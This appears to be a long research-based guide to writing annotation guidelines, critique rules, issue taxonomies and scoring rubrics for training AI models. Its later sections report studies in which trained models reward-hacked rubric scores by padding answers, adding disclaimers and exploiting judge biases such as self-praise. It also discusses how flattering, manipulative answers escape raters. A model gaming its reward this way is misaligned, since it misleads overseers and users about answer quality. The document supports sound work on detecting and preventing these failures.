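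For example, a summary might get a date wrong. A labeler who notices the error gives the summary a 6 and has to write a critique, so it enters the training data as flawed. A labeler who misses the error or never checks the date gives it a 7, so it enters the data as flawless.

The rule also forces labelers who feel that an answer deserves a 6, but can't say why, to either come up with a reason or raise the rating to 7. Something similar happened when labelers corrected an answer in several steps. The team counted the last version as flawless and all earlier ones as flawed, so labelers in effect approved any problems that remained when they stopped.

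The critic model could not decline to criticise an answer. In its training examples, every critique followed the word "Yes", which meant that the answer had flaws, and the team made the model criticise even perfect answers. The team could use a separate score, learned from the labels for flawed and flawless answers, to decide whether to request a critique. In some experiments, they also used this score to pick the best of eight candidate answers. A type of flaw that labelers routinely miss would not lower a candidate's score.

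Labelers missed flaws when they worked without help. They wrote a critique of 54% of the model's answers on their own and 78% with suggestions from a critic model. Under the silence rule, 46% of answers would count as flawless in the first case and 22% in the second. Some of the additional critiques were surely wrong, but the companion test with planted flaws suggests that most were not. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, and the people who had planted the flaws judged about the same share of critiques valid in both conditions (73% and 71%). The passages in these experiments were longer than those in the training data, so labelers probably missed fewer flaws when they produced the training labels.

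OpenAI later found overlooked flaws in ChatGPT's training data too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a critic model, CriticGPT, on answers that one annotator had rated "flawless". Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer thought the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had objected to, and a confident critique may have swayed some reviewers. Still, a second reading without a critique seems to be a weak way to check that an answer has no flaws, probably because the second reader tends to overlook the same things as the first.

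### What longer critiques catch and invent

CriticGPT also gives the clearest measurements of how length affects a critique. OpenAI built it from GPT-4 to review code, and although today's models are far stronger, the design of the test is still sound. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the team knew what a good critique should find. Contractors then rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained at least one nitpick or "fake problem".

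Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall, the share of real problems a critic finds, and precision, the share of its claims that are true. The pattern seems to hold for people too. Human critiques in the training data averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for model critiques. They contained far fewer nitpicks and fake problems, but they also caught fewer bugs. To explain the missed bugs, the team ranked the shortness of the human reviews ahead of gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

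CriticGPT had an adjustable length setting. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the code, with a comment on each. To produce one, the system makes the model start a quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that a reward model scores highest, and makes the model add another quotation to each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

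reward model score + length setting × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. If the length setting is 0.1, the shorter critique wins 1.2 to 0.9. If it is 0.3, the longer one wins 1.9 to 1.6. The team tried four settings, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four or five comments. Higher settings made critiques more comprehensive but added spurious claims. The team's default was the setting that averaged four comments, and they could change it without retraining the critic.

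Part of this trade-off comes simply from the number of comments. If each comment has a 10% chance of being spurious, independently of the others, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing at least one spurious claim, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. Contractors reported only whether a critique contained any nitpick or fake problem, so their ratings don't show whether the fifth comment was less reliable than the first. If later comments are as good as earlier ones, a minimum length mostly just takes up annotators' time, but if annotators start with what they are sure of and then search for more to say, it adds their weakest comments.

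The 2025 story study also compared short and long feedback from models. When Rashkin and colleagues asked for one sentence on the story's most important problem, the feedback averaged 97 characters and scored 0.54 out of 1 for identifying it. Two prompts that asked for a bulleted list instead produced feedback averaging 445 characters, which scored 0.72, and 543 characters, which scored 0.68. So models can often find the biggest problem but fail to choose it when they can name only one. A tight length limit therefore works only if the critic can rank problems by importance.

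The lists also scored higher for correctness, at 0.75 against 0.69, which seems to contradict the CriticGPT result. These scores are weak evidence about how much of the longer feedback was invented, because a list with some correct and some incorrect points scored 0.5, while a single incorrect sentence scored 0. A list with one good point and four invented ones could still score higher than a wrong sentence. The comparison is good evidence that longer feedback finds more.

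### Long feedback and long answers

HelpSteer3 compared two sources of feedback for the same editor, a general model prompted to revise its own answers. The feedback came either from NVIDIA's trained feedback model or from the editor itself. The editor's own feedback was 4 to 5 times as long according to one passage in the paper, and 3 to 4 times as long according to another.

| Feedback | Average answer (characters) | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
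|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 2,200 | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| From the trained feedback model | 2,321 | 8.94 | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| From the general model | 3,587 | 9.11 | 64.6 | 84.6 |

The last three columns are benchmarks on which another model judges the answers, and AlpacaEval corrects for length. Longer feedback added almost 1,300 characters to the average answer and improved one of the three scores. The differences on Arena Hard are within the margin of error. The editor was the same, so the feedback must have caused the longer answers, but the two kinds of feedback differed in more than length.

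The two models' critiques also differed in content, judging by the samples Wang and colleagues published, which all concern a literature review on AI in patient care. The general model wrote about 235 words. It criticized the review for its brief discussion, unexplained methods and lack of directions for future research, all of which an editor can fix only by adding text. The trained model's three comments had 53 to 60 words each. One recommended adding more on the challenges of AI, but also called the review lengthy and recommended making it more concise. The editor might have written long answers even if the general model had made the same criticisms in 60 words.

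The general model's most serious criticism was that the review used fictional citations, which none of the trained model's comments mentioned. The general model may have invented this fault. Its example was "Char, D. S., et al. (2018)", and D. S. Char and colleagues did publish an article in 2018 on the ethics of machine learning in health care. The trained model's omission is therefore a weaker argument for longer critiques than it first appears.

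Other results from the same project also make length a doubtful explanation. NVIDIA trained two versions of a dedicated edit model, one that received feedback and one that did not. The version without feedback wrote longer answers (2,534 characters against 2,284), so feedback can also lead an editor to write less. One could isolate the effect of length by giving the editor the general model's feedback both in full and as a summary that keeps every request.

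The samples also suggest that a minimum length set for annotators may affect how much a trained model writes. Human annotators had to write at least 50 words, and the three who commented on "Tourism marriage" wrote only slightly more. The feedback model trained on such comments wrote about the same amount, while the general model, given a similar prompt, wrote four times as much. However, there are only a handful of samples, and the feedback model's prompt also asked for a brief explanation in 2 to 10 sentences. If the pattern holds, the feedback model has learned how much people write when they must write at least 50 words, which may have little to do with how much critique the answer needs.

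### Evidence from surveys and jam tasting

In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009) varied the size of the answer box in surveys of university students. A larger box made little difference to students who responded early, but late responders gave better answers, measured by the amount and type of information. An introduction that drew attention to the length and quality of answers helped both groups. The size of a text field may therefore work as an unwritten length rule, especially for annotators with little motivation. But the students were describing their own views and experiences, so the study couldn't show whether more space leads people to write things that aren't true, which is the main risk of longer critiques.

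Having to give reasons can also change the judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams, and 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then adjust their preferences to fit. An annotator who has to write 50 words on why an answer is unsatisfying could likewise mark it down for something easy to describe, such as its headings.

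The effect of requiring reasons depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating factual quantities. Finding a bug or a false claim is more like estimating a fact, while judging warmth or tone is more like judging an advertisement. It therefore seems sensible to require reasons for alleged errors and to be more careful about requiring them in matters of taste. If a project needs both a rating and a critique, annotators could give the rating first so that writing the critique doesn't change it.

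### Choosing a length rule

Asking for detail directly works better than setting a minimum word count. A guideline can ask where the problem is, what is wrong, and how it would affect the user. This rules out comments like "could be better" as effectively as a 50-word minimum does, while still allowing a clear error to be described in one line. If praise is also needed, collecting it in a separate field keeps it from padding the critique.

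It works better to limit the number of problems in a critique than the number of words, since annotators can then explain a serious fault properly. The limit should be looser for bad answers, where Elgohary and colleagues' annotators left the most out. When a model drafts the critiques, it is probably better to ask for a longer list of problems and choose the important ones in a separate step than to ask for only the most important one.

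Annotators should explicitly state when they find no problems. A blank field can mean that the answer is good, that the annotator ran out of time, or that they didn't understand the topic, so developers should treat it as missing data. Saunders and colleagues did something close to this in a later task, where they asked labelers who had rejected all of a model's critiques whether any helpful critique existed. It also helps if annotators record what they checked, so that nobody reads "dates and names checked, no errors" as approval of the reasoning. Developers could then check how often "no problems found" is wrong by planting known flaws in some answers.

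None of these teams collected critiques of the same answers with and without a minimum length, trained a model on each set, and compared the results, so the claim that a minimum length teaches models to find fault where there is none is still a plausible guess. McAleese and colleagues described a more ambitious experiment, with a separate round of data collection and training for each balance of precision and recall, and called it prohibitively expensive. Researchers could run a smaller test by randomly assigning annotators to a 50-word minimum or no minimum, training a small critic on each set of critiques, and counting the faults each critic reports in answers known to be correct.

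## Drawing up the list of issue types

Many guidelines also give annotators an issue taxonomy, or list of problem types, to choose from. Developers can then count complaints by type, because "the date is wrong" and "this happened in 1912" are both recorded as accuracy problems. Annotators can take the list as a description of what the developer wants them to find. Whoever draws it up has to decide which types to include, how finely to divide them, whether a critique can have more than one, and where to put complaints that fit none of them. The guideline also needs a way to record severity.

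### Lists from published projects

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI sorted critiques into coverage, accuracy, coherence and other. They defined a coverage problem as missing information, an accuracy problem as incorrect information, and a coherence problem as poor, confusing or nonsensical writing. They also tried asking labelers to highlight evidence for their critiques. Accuracy and coherence critiques needed a highlight in the summary, while coverage critiques needed one in the original passage, because the missing information wasn't in the summary. Critiques marked "other" needed no highlight, which made that category the easiest one for a vague complaint but also the best one for a fault with no exact location.

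*Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) divides problems more finely. Its critic model reviews the explanations other models give for their answers to multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Each critique describes the most significant flaw and assigns it to one of eight types: misunderstanding the question, lack of justification, incorrect information, missing information, incorrect reasoning, incomplete reasoning, an answer that doesn't match the explanation, and irrelevant material. The critic can choose "None" if there is no flaw, but there is no "other" option. Gu and colleagues took the types from the theory of Socratic questioning.

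Finer types can help developers decide what to fix. A model that gets facts wrong needs different training from one that draws bad conclusions from correct facts, and OpenAI's "accuracy" type could cover both. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B were about equally accurate on science questions, but when they answered wrongly, incorrect information was more often the main flaw in Llama's explanation than in GPT-3.5's. The drawback is that similar types overlap. If an explanation leaves out a fact it needs for its last step, one annotator may choose "missing information" and another "incomplete reasoning".

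*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiCritique, a project that had GPT-4 write up to 15 criteria for each user question instead of using a fixed list for answers. Four models then criticised an answer, giving each flaw a location, one criterion and a severity from negligible to severe. The models had to list two flaws in the same sentence separately. Criteria written for one question can fit it closely, but developers can't easily add up complaints across questions whose criteria differ.

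MultiCritique also lists faults in the critiques themselves, and GPT-4 used that list to grade every entry. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar list for a benchmark that tests how well models write critiques.

| List | What it classifies | Types | Catch-all | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in summaries | 4 | Yes | Four levels, each about twice as bad as the last |
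| Digital Socrates | Flaws in explanations | 8 | No | One score from 0 to 5 for the whole explanation |
| MultiCritique (answers) | Flaws in answers | Up to 15 per question | No, but broad criteria as a fallback | Four levels |
| MultiCritique (critiques) | Faults in critiques | 6, plus "correct" | No | 0 to 5 penalty points |
| CriticEval | Faults in critiques | 11, plus "other" | Yes | Average score of critiques with each fault |

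MultiCritique gives a critique 5 penalty points for criticising sound content, 4 for an inaccurate description or a bad suggestion, 2 for the wrong criterion, and 1 for the wrong severity or an unhelpful suggestion. The team added up the points for each critique and trained a reward model to prefer critiques with clearly lower totals. But there is no penalty for missing a flaw. A critique that reports nothing would get 0 points, so it would be preferred to one that gets 6 points for finding three real flaws but assigning each to the wrong criterion.

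A further check makes this outcome less likely. Several models revised the answer using each critique, and the team kept a pair of critiques only if the preferred one led to better revisions. Missing a flaw should still carry a penalty, because it is a common fault. In *CriticEval*, overlooked errors and missing or poor suggestions were the most frequent faults when models criticised a single answer.

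### Where a flattering answer ends up

Suppose a nurse asks a model to summarise her plan to resign and open a bakery. The answer is a pleasure to read and correctly states every important figure, including the four months her savings would last. But it also praises her courage and ends, "Only you can decide whether four months of savings should stand between you and the life you deserve." It leaves her more eager to resign than the figures justify.

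On OpenAI's list, this answer has no coverage, accuracy or coherence problem, so a labeler who objects to the pressure has to choose "other". That choice may have little effect on the critic model, because its training examples contained the text of each critique but not the category. If the labeler writes that the last sentence pushes the reader towards resigning, the critic can learn from that comment. The greater risk is that the labeler checks the three named categories, finds nothing, and records the answer as flawless. Even if labelers report the pressure, a developer who looks only at the category counts will just see a few more entries under "other".

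Digital Socrates was meant for science explanations, where flattery rarely comes up, but another developer might borrow its list. An annotator could then label the manipulative answer "None" and give it a score of 5, which means "completely correct". "Irrelevant" would fit the praise, but a model trained on that label might learn to drop the compliments and keep the last sentence, which is relevant to her decision. "Incorrect reasoning" comes closer if the annotator treats the appeal to courage as a bad argument. And because each critique covers only the main flaw, an annotator who found a wrong figure elsewhere in the answer could write about that instead of the manipulation.

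In MultiCritique, the result depends on the criteria that GPT-4 writes for the question. For a summary of a business plan, these might well be completeness, accuracy and clarity. If a critic objects to the last sentence under "clarity", GPT-4 may rate the flaw as real but the criterion as wrong, and the critic loses 2 points. GPT-4 may instead rate the sentence as clear and the criticism as undeserved, and the critic loses 5. The critic loses nothing by staying silent, so it could learn not to object to manipulation. The team also trained the critic to write the criteria before its critique, so it could learn to leave manipulation off the list too. Developers can prevent this fairly easily, because the prompt lets them supply criteria that GPT-4 has to keep.

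*CriticEval* also sorts errors in answers by how hard they are to find and fix, and manipulation would probably count as "subtle". Subtle errors made up 48% of the errors in high-quality answers and only 9% in low-quality ones. But the benchmark scores critiques against reference critiques that GPT-4 drafted and people revised. If the reference omits the manipulation, a critic that points it out may lose marks for criticising correct content. Lan and colleagues use these scores for testing, not training, but a developer who picks the top-scoring critic could choose one that ignores manipulation.

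These are predictions from the wording of the lists. If they are right, the answering model would learn that flattery is not penalized. Where annotators also give an overall rating, it could even learn that flattery raises that rating, because people tend to enjoy being flattered.

### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

An experiment from 1978 suggests that annotators will use "other" too little for issues the list leaves out. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), showed students a fault tree, a branching chart of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full chart had six main branches, such as battery and fuel problems, plus "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many out of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

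Other students saw a chart with only three of the six branches. Those who saw the full chart had assigned 39 failures to the three missing branches and about 8 to "other", so "other" should have risen to about 47. It only doubled, to roughly 16, and the remaining 31 went to the three branches still on the chart. Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students.

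The instructions had already told the students that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but this warning didn't solve the problem. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the effect: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people trust the chart to include the main causes. If annotators trust a guideline's list too much, a stronger warning might help, but if the missing problems don't come to mind, annotators need to look for problems before they see the list. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened chart, though they still didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

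The students estimated how often things go wrong in general, whereas an annotator reads an actual answer and may notice a problem that isn't on the list. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to interpret "other" than about what annotators will find. Few complaints under "other" don't show that the list is nearly complete, because annotators may have filed some of the missing problems under the named categories.

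Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for a similar effect in judgments of AI answers. One group of crowdworkers checked answers for ten types of error and then rated their overall quality. Another group rated the same answers without seeing the list. For almost every error type, the reported errors correlated more strongly with the first group's ratings than with the second's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking the list influenced the ratings. That is plausible, but the correlation would be higher even if the list had no influence, because anyone who mistakenly sees an error will probably also lower their rating. A fairer test would show the list to a third group and compare their ratings with errors that other people had reported.

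### Problems that stay hidden even on the list

The same study also gives a good reason to have a list. When people rated answers by whatever standards they liked, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less. If a developer collects only overall ratings, a model can make a fair number of factual errors without lowering its ratings much. Four error types had no measurable influence on the ratings, but each occurred in fewer than nine of the 900 answers, so the study was unlikely to detect an effect.

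But listing factual errors doesn't ensure that annotators find them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers checked the answers using a form that listed factual errors and told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group reported a factual error, leaving out refusals.

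| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, which may have affected their judgments, but the gap is very large. Looking facts up takes effort, and a confident tone probably makes it seem unnecessary. The answer to the nurse could escape scrutiny in the same way, since its accurate figures and polished prose give an annotator little reason to look for manipulation.

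Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that this affects trained models. People rated Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, as more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

Annotators also find it hard to judge each type separately. Some answers in the study belonged to a different question, which should have counted against their relevance but not their factual accuracy. Crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well, despite instructions to keep the types separate. A high count for one type can therefore partly reflect a general dislike of the answer.

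### What a list adds

Translation research has compared detailed error lists with simple ratings on a large scale. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked professional translators to mark all errors, up to five per segment, in translations from a public competition. The translators gave each error a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowdworkers had put a human translation last of the nine they ranked, but the professionals put it second of ten, behind only another human translation. For English to German, the competition's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, had put one of three human translations last of ten, but the professionals ranked all three at the top.

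The error list seems to account for little of these changes. Freitag and colleagues also asked a separate group of professionals to rate the translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors. For English to German, their ranking matched the one from the error list except that the systems in sixth and seventh place were swapped. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were also nearly identical. If the goal is only to rank systems, hiring experts apparently matters more than giving them a detailed list.

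The list helps explain the ranking. One English-to-German system, eTranslation, came sixth overall but fourth for fluency and seventh for accuracy. Its developers would know to work on accuracy first, which they could not learn from a single rating.

Another argument for lists is that annotators using the same types can agree. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, on a measure where 1 is perfect. When annotators can mark every type that applies, as the crowdworkers of Gu and colleagues could, the figure depends on what counts as agreement. If one person marks "missing information" and "irrelevant" and another marks "missing information" and "incorrect reasoning", they agree on one type but differ on the other.

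Annotators may also agree only because they all used the same list. If "irrelevant" is the nearest type for flattery, ten annotators might all choose it even though none of them thinks irrelevance is the problem. Agreement also tends to be highest for problems that are easy to see, like refusals, so a developer who drops the types with low agreement will drop the ones that are harder to see. A type would have better support if people who had never seen the list independently complained about the same thing in their own words.

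Lists also help with rare problems, which annotators may not think to look for. But a problem that occurs in one answer out of 200 will appear only about five times in a thousand answers, so developers need to add examples if they want to know whether annotators recognise it.

### Attaching severity

Freitag and colleagues had translators record severity separately from category. A major error counted 5 points and a minor one 1. Minor punctuation errors counted 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse counted 25. These weights can matter more than the number of errors. The second-place Chinese-to-English translation had more points for minor errors than any other, but far fewer for major ones than the machine translations.

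The team tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. This makes sense for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure how much an error harms a reader. Training needs a different justification because the weights influence which faults a model learns most strongly to avoid.

Suppose the answer to the nurse has one major fault, the manipulation, and a plainer answer has four minor typos. With the translation weights, the manipulative answer loses 5 points and the plainer one loses 4, so the manipulative answer is worse. On OpenAI's scale, a major fault equals about four minor ones, so the answers roughly tie. If every fault counts the same, the manipulative answer is clearly better, with one fault against four.

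More severity levels allow finer distinctions but are harder to apply. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" level that many translation schemes have, because they expected annotators to disagree about where it began. They included a "neutral" level with a weight of 0 for purely subjective opinions, which is a good way to record nitpicks without affecting the score. However, annotators could also mark manipulation as neutral if they see it as a matter of taste, so a guideline with such a level should give examples of what doesn't belong there.

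### Building a list from open critiques

A safer way to build a list is to start by having several people critique a few hundred answers in their own words, including some that the developer has deliberately made flattering, evasive or misleading. The critiques show which problems people notice unprompted, and the planted faults show some of the problems they miss. Developers should list important problems even if nobody noticed them, because annotators most need reminders of those.

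The next step is to group the critiques into types, preferably by what would fix the problem. Hosking and colleagues did something similar with reasons that crowdworkers and experts had given for their ratings in an earlier study, removing those that seemed too subjective, such as ease of understanding. Flattery could easily be removed for the same reason, but a developer can keep it on the list by describing its effect: "The answer pushes the reader towards a decision by means other than relevant facts and reasons." Annotators will then be answering the same question, though they will still disagree about some cases.

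A pilot then shows where the list fails. Freitag and colleagues added their category for garbled segments only after a pilot. The developer can also check which types annotators confuse, and merge any two they can't tell apart if both lead to the same fix.

For most projects, each critique should cover one problem and have one main type, with an optional second type. This keeps the counts simple without forcing annotators to choose between "irrelevant" and "manipulative" when both apply. Allowing only one critique per answer, as in Digital Socrates, is riskier because lesser faults never enter the data.

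"Other" should stay on the list permanently and require a short explanation. It shouldn't take more work than the named types, or annotators will force complaints into the nearest named type. The fault-tree experiment also suggests asking annotators to describe the most serious problem in their own words before they see the list. They can then choose a type, and the developer can compare the two.

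Someone then has to read the complaints filed under "other", perhaps once a month, and turn recurring ones into new types. They should also read a sample from the named types, since some complaints there may belong under a type that doesn't exist yet. When the list changes, annotators should relabel some of the older critiques. Otherwise a sudden rise in manipulation complaints might mean only that the type is new.

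## Writing rubrics that score answers

Like the severity scales for critiques, a rubric gives each item a weight, and training uses these weights directly in the reward. In a typical example from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, a user has neck pain from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. The criteria quoted in *OPD Before RL* (2026) give 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for advising the user to text less and call more. They subtract 5 if the answer doesn't recommend professional help in case certain symptoms appear or get worse. Advice to hold the phone at eye level might help the neck as much as advice to call, but it doesn't earn the 6 points.

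### The reward formula

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, calculate the reward as

R = [ Σ₊ *w* × *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) ] ÷ Σ |*w*|

where *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights and the second those with negative weights. An answer therefore earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and every negative one it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

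Suppose a rubric has nine positive criteria of weight 10, each asking for a different fact, and one negative criterion, "contains a false claim", whose weight *v* an answer earns by making no false claims. A short, accurate answer gives five of the facts, while a padded answer gives eight but also makes a false claim. If *v* is 10, the short answer gets (50 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.60 and the padded one gets 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80. The short answer wins only if 50 + *v* is more than 80, so *v* must exceed 30, which would be a quarter of the total weight of 120. The criterion is also all-or-nothing, so further false claims after the first don't lower the padded answer's score.

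HealthBench uses a slightly different rule, subtracting the penalties from the points earned and dividing by the positive points alone. This gives 0.56 and 0.78 in the example, and the short answer still needs *v* to exceed 30. The two rules are equivalent under GRPO, the training method in most of the experiments below. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward and divides by the spread, which cancels the difference between the rules. Subtracting the average also removes the influence of any criterion on which all the sampled answers get the same verdict. If they all contain a false claim, for example, even a very large *v* has no effect on training.

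### What experts were told to write

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions. They assigned each criterion one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight between −10 and 10 within that level's range. Their instructions defined negative criteria as describing undesired properties, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. The published rules set no minimum number of negative criteria.

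Some of the other rules probably favour presence-based criteria. The rubric had to cover "all aspects of a perfect response", and it is easier to list what such a response contains than the faults it avoids. Each criterion also had to include all the information needed to score it, as "states that the deadline is 30 days" does. To score "contains no false claims", the verifier would have to know the law. The maximum penalty for one false claim is 10 points, the same as the maximum reward for one essential fact, and the rules forbid penalising the same mistake twice. In the worked example, *v* could never go above 10, so the padded answer would lose only if it made several mistakes that the experts had foreseen.

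For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked scientists, consultants and finance professionals to write about 15 to 60 criteria per task, each with a justification and an importance level. The levels were critical, major, minor and additional, with no negative ones. A few criteria set limits anyway, such as "Keep Task 2 within 160 words total", but a false claim lowers an answer's score only if it makes the answer fail a listed criterion. More care might not fix this, since the experts already spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and reviewers marked 41.4% of their criteria as needing improvement.

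*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that HealthBench's physicians could give criteria positive or negative points. Their instructions must at least have allowed negative criteria, but the finished rubrics don't show whether anyone asked the physicians to write them.

A negative weight also doesn't guarantee that a criterion is absence-based. The 5-point penalty in the neck-pain rubric is for omitting a recommendation, so in practice it rewards including one. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), an adaptation of HealthBench for Japan, describes a rubric on leg cramps that awards 9 and 10 points for two pieces of advice and deducts the same amounts for omitting them. An answer with both scores 38 points more than an answer with neither, twice the difference the positive criteria suggest. Another rubric deducts 8 points for telling the user what to do when the emergency services arrive, which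 is good advice. So counting negative weights is a poor way to measure how well a rubric protects against faults.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. Their rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. An AI classifier sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria had 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. If the worked example had the same share, *v* would be about 8.5. Almost half of the weight was for making specific statements, and only 3.6% was for the answer being correct throughout.

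Three strong models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When these judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The table shows their average scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
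| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its share of the absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

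After training, answers met the criteria about overall correctness slightly more often (39.1%, up from 36.2%), although the judges thought the answers had become less accurate. The all-or-nothing verdict may explain this, because most answers already failed these criteria before training, so extra errors couldn't lower their scores.

The evidence that the mix of criteria caused the decline is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They compared answers to the same prompts from versions of the model at different points in training. When a version met more presence-based criteria, its answers tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the model seems to have made more mistakes mostly because its answers contained more claims. The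 team didn't train on rubrics with different mixes of criteria, and they trained only once in each setting.

The judges' instructions for scoring without the rubric weren't neutral either, since judges had to count false claims and prefer a short, fully accurate answer to one that "lists many items but gets several wrong". Some of the 78.4% must come from that wording. The decline in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a separate count also found more incorrect claims as training went on.

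The team also tested the trained model on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. Judges with and without the rubric chose the same model on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% for the RubricHub rubrics. The higher agreement is consistent with a more balanced rubric tracking quality better, but the prompts were also different and the answers lengthened less.

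### Verifier errors and gaps in the rubric

A rubric can reward a bad answer even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In the worked example, crediting the padded answer with a ninth fact it never states would be a verifier error. If every verdict is right and the padded answer still wins, the rubric has a gap. Mahmoud and colleagues measured verifier errors by comparing the training verifier with the three judges on the same rubric. They looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing the judges' preferences with and without it.

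At regular intervals, the team looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. With the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Overall quality also fell less with the stronger verifier, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But the split between 85.8% and 78.4% comes from a run with the stronger verifier, so better verdicts alone did not close that gap.

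Rubric writers can prevent some verifier errors. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied, and in the rest it accepted a loosely related statement. Splitting criteria that have several parts, as the PRBench instructions required, should help with the first group, the largest.

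In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased their judge. Each bias added 0.5 to an answer's reward if the answer had one feature: particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. This is mathematically the same as adding an unintended criterion that rewards the feature's presence, so the experiment also shows what one bad criterion can do. They trained a small model with each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and HealthBench. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

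The model began exploiting the bias after 68 to 478 training steps, generally sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. The bias toward self-praise took the longest to exploit on both sets of tasks but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model trained with that bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any added bias and 42.8 for the untrained model. The timing suggests that rubric writers should be especially careful with criteria for features that good answers often have, such as clear headings or a disclaimer, because these criteria look reasonable and a model may learn to exploit them quickly.

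### How the mix of criteria changed the answers

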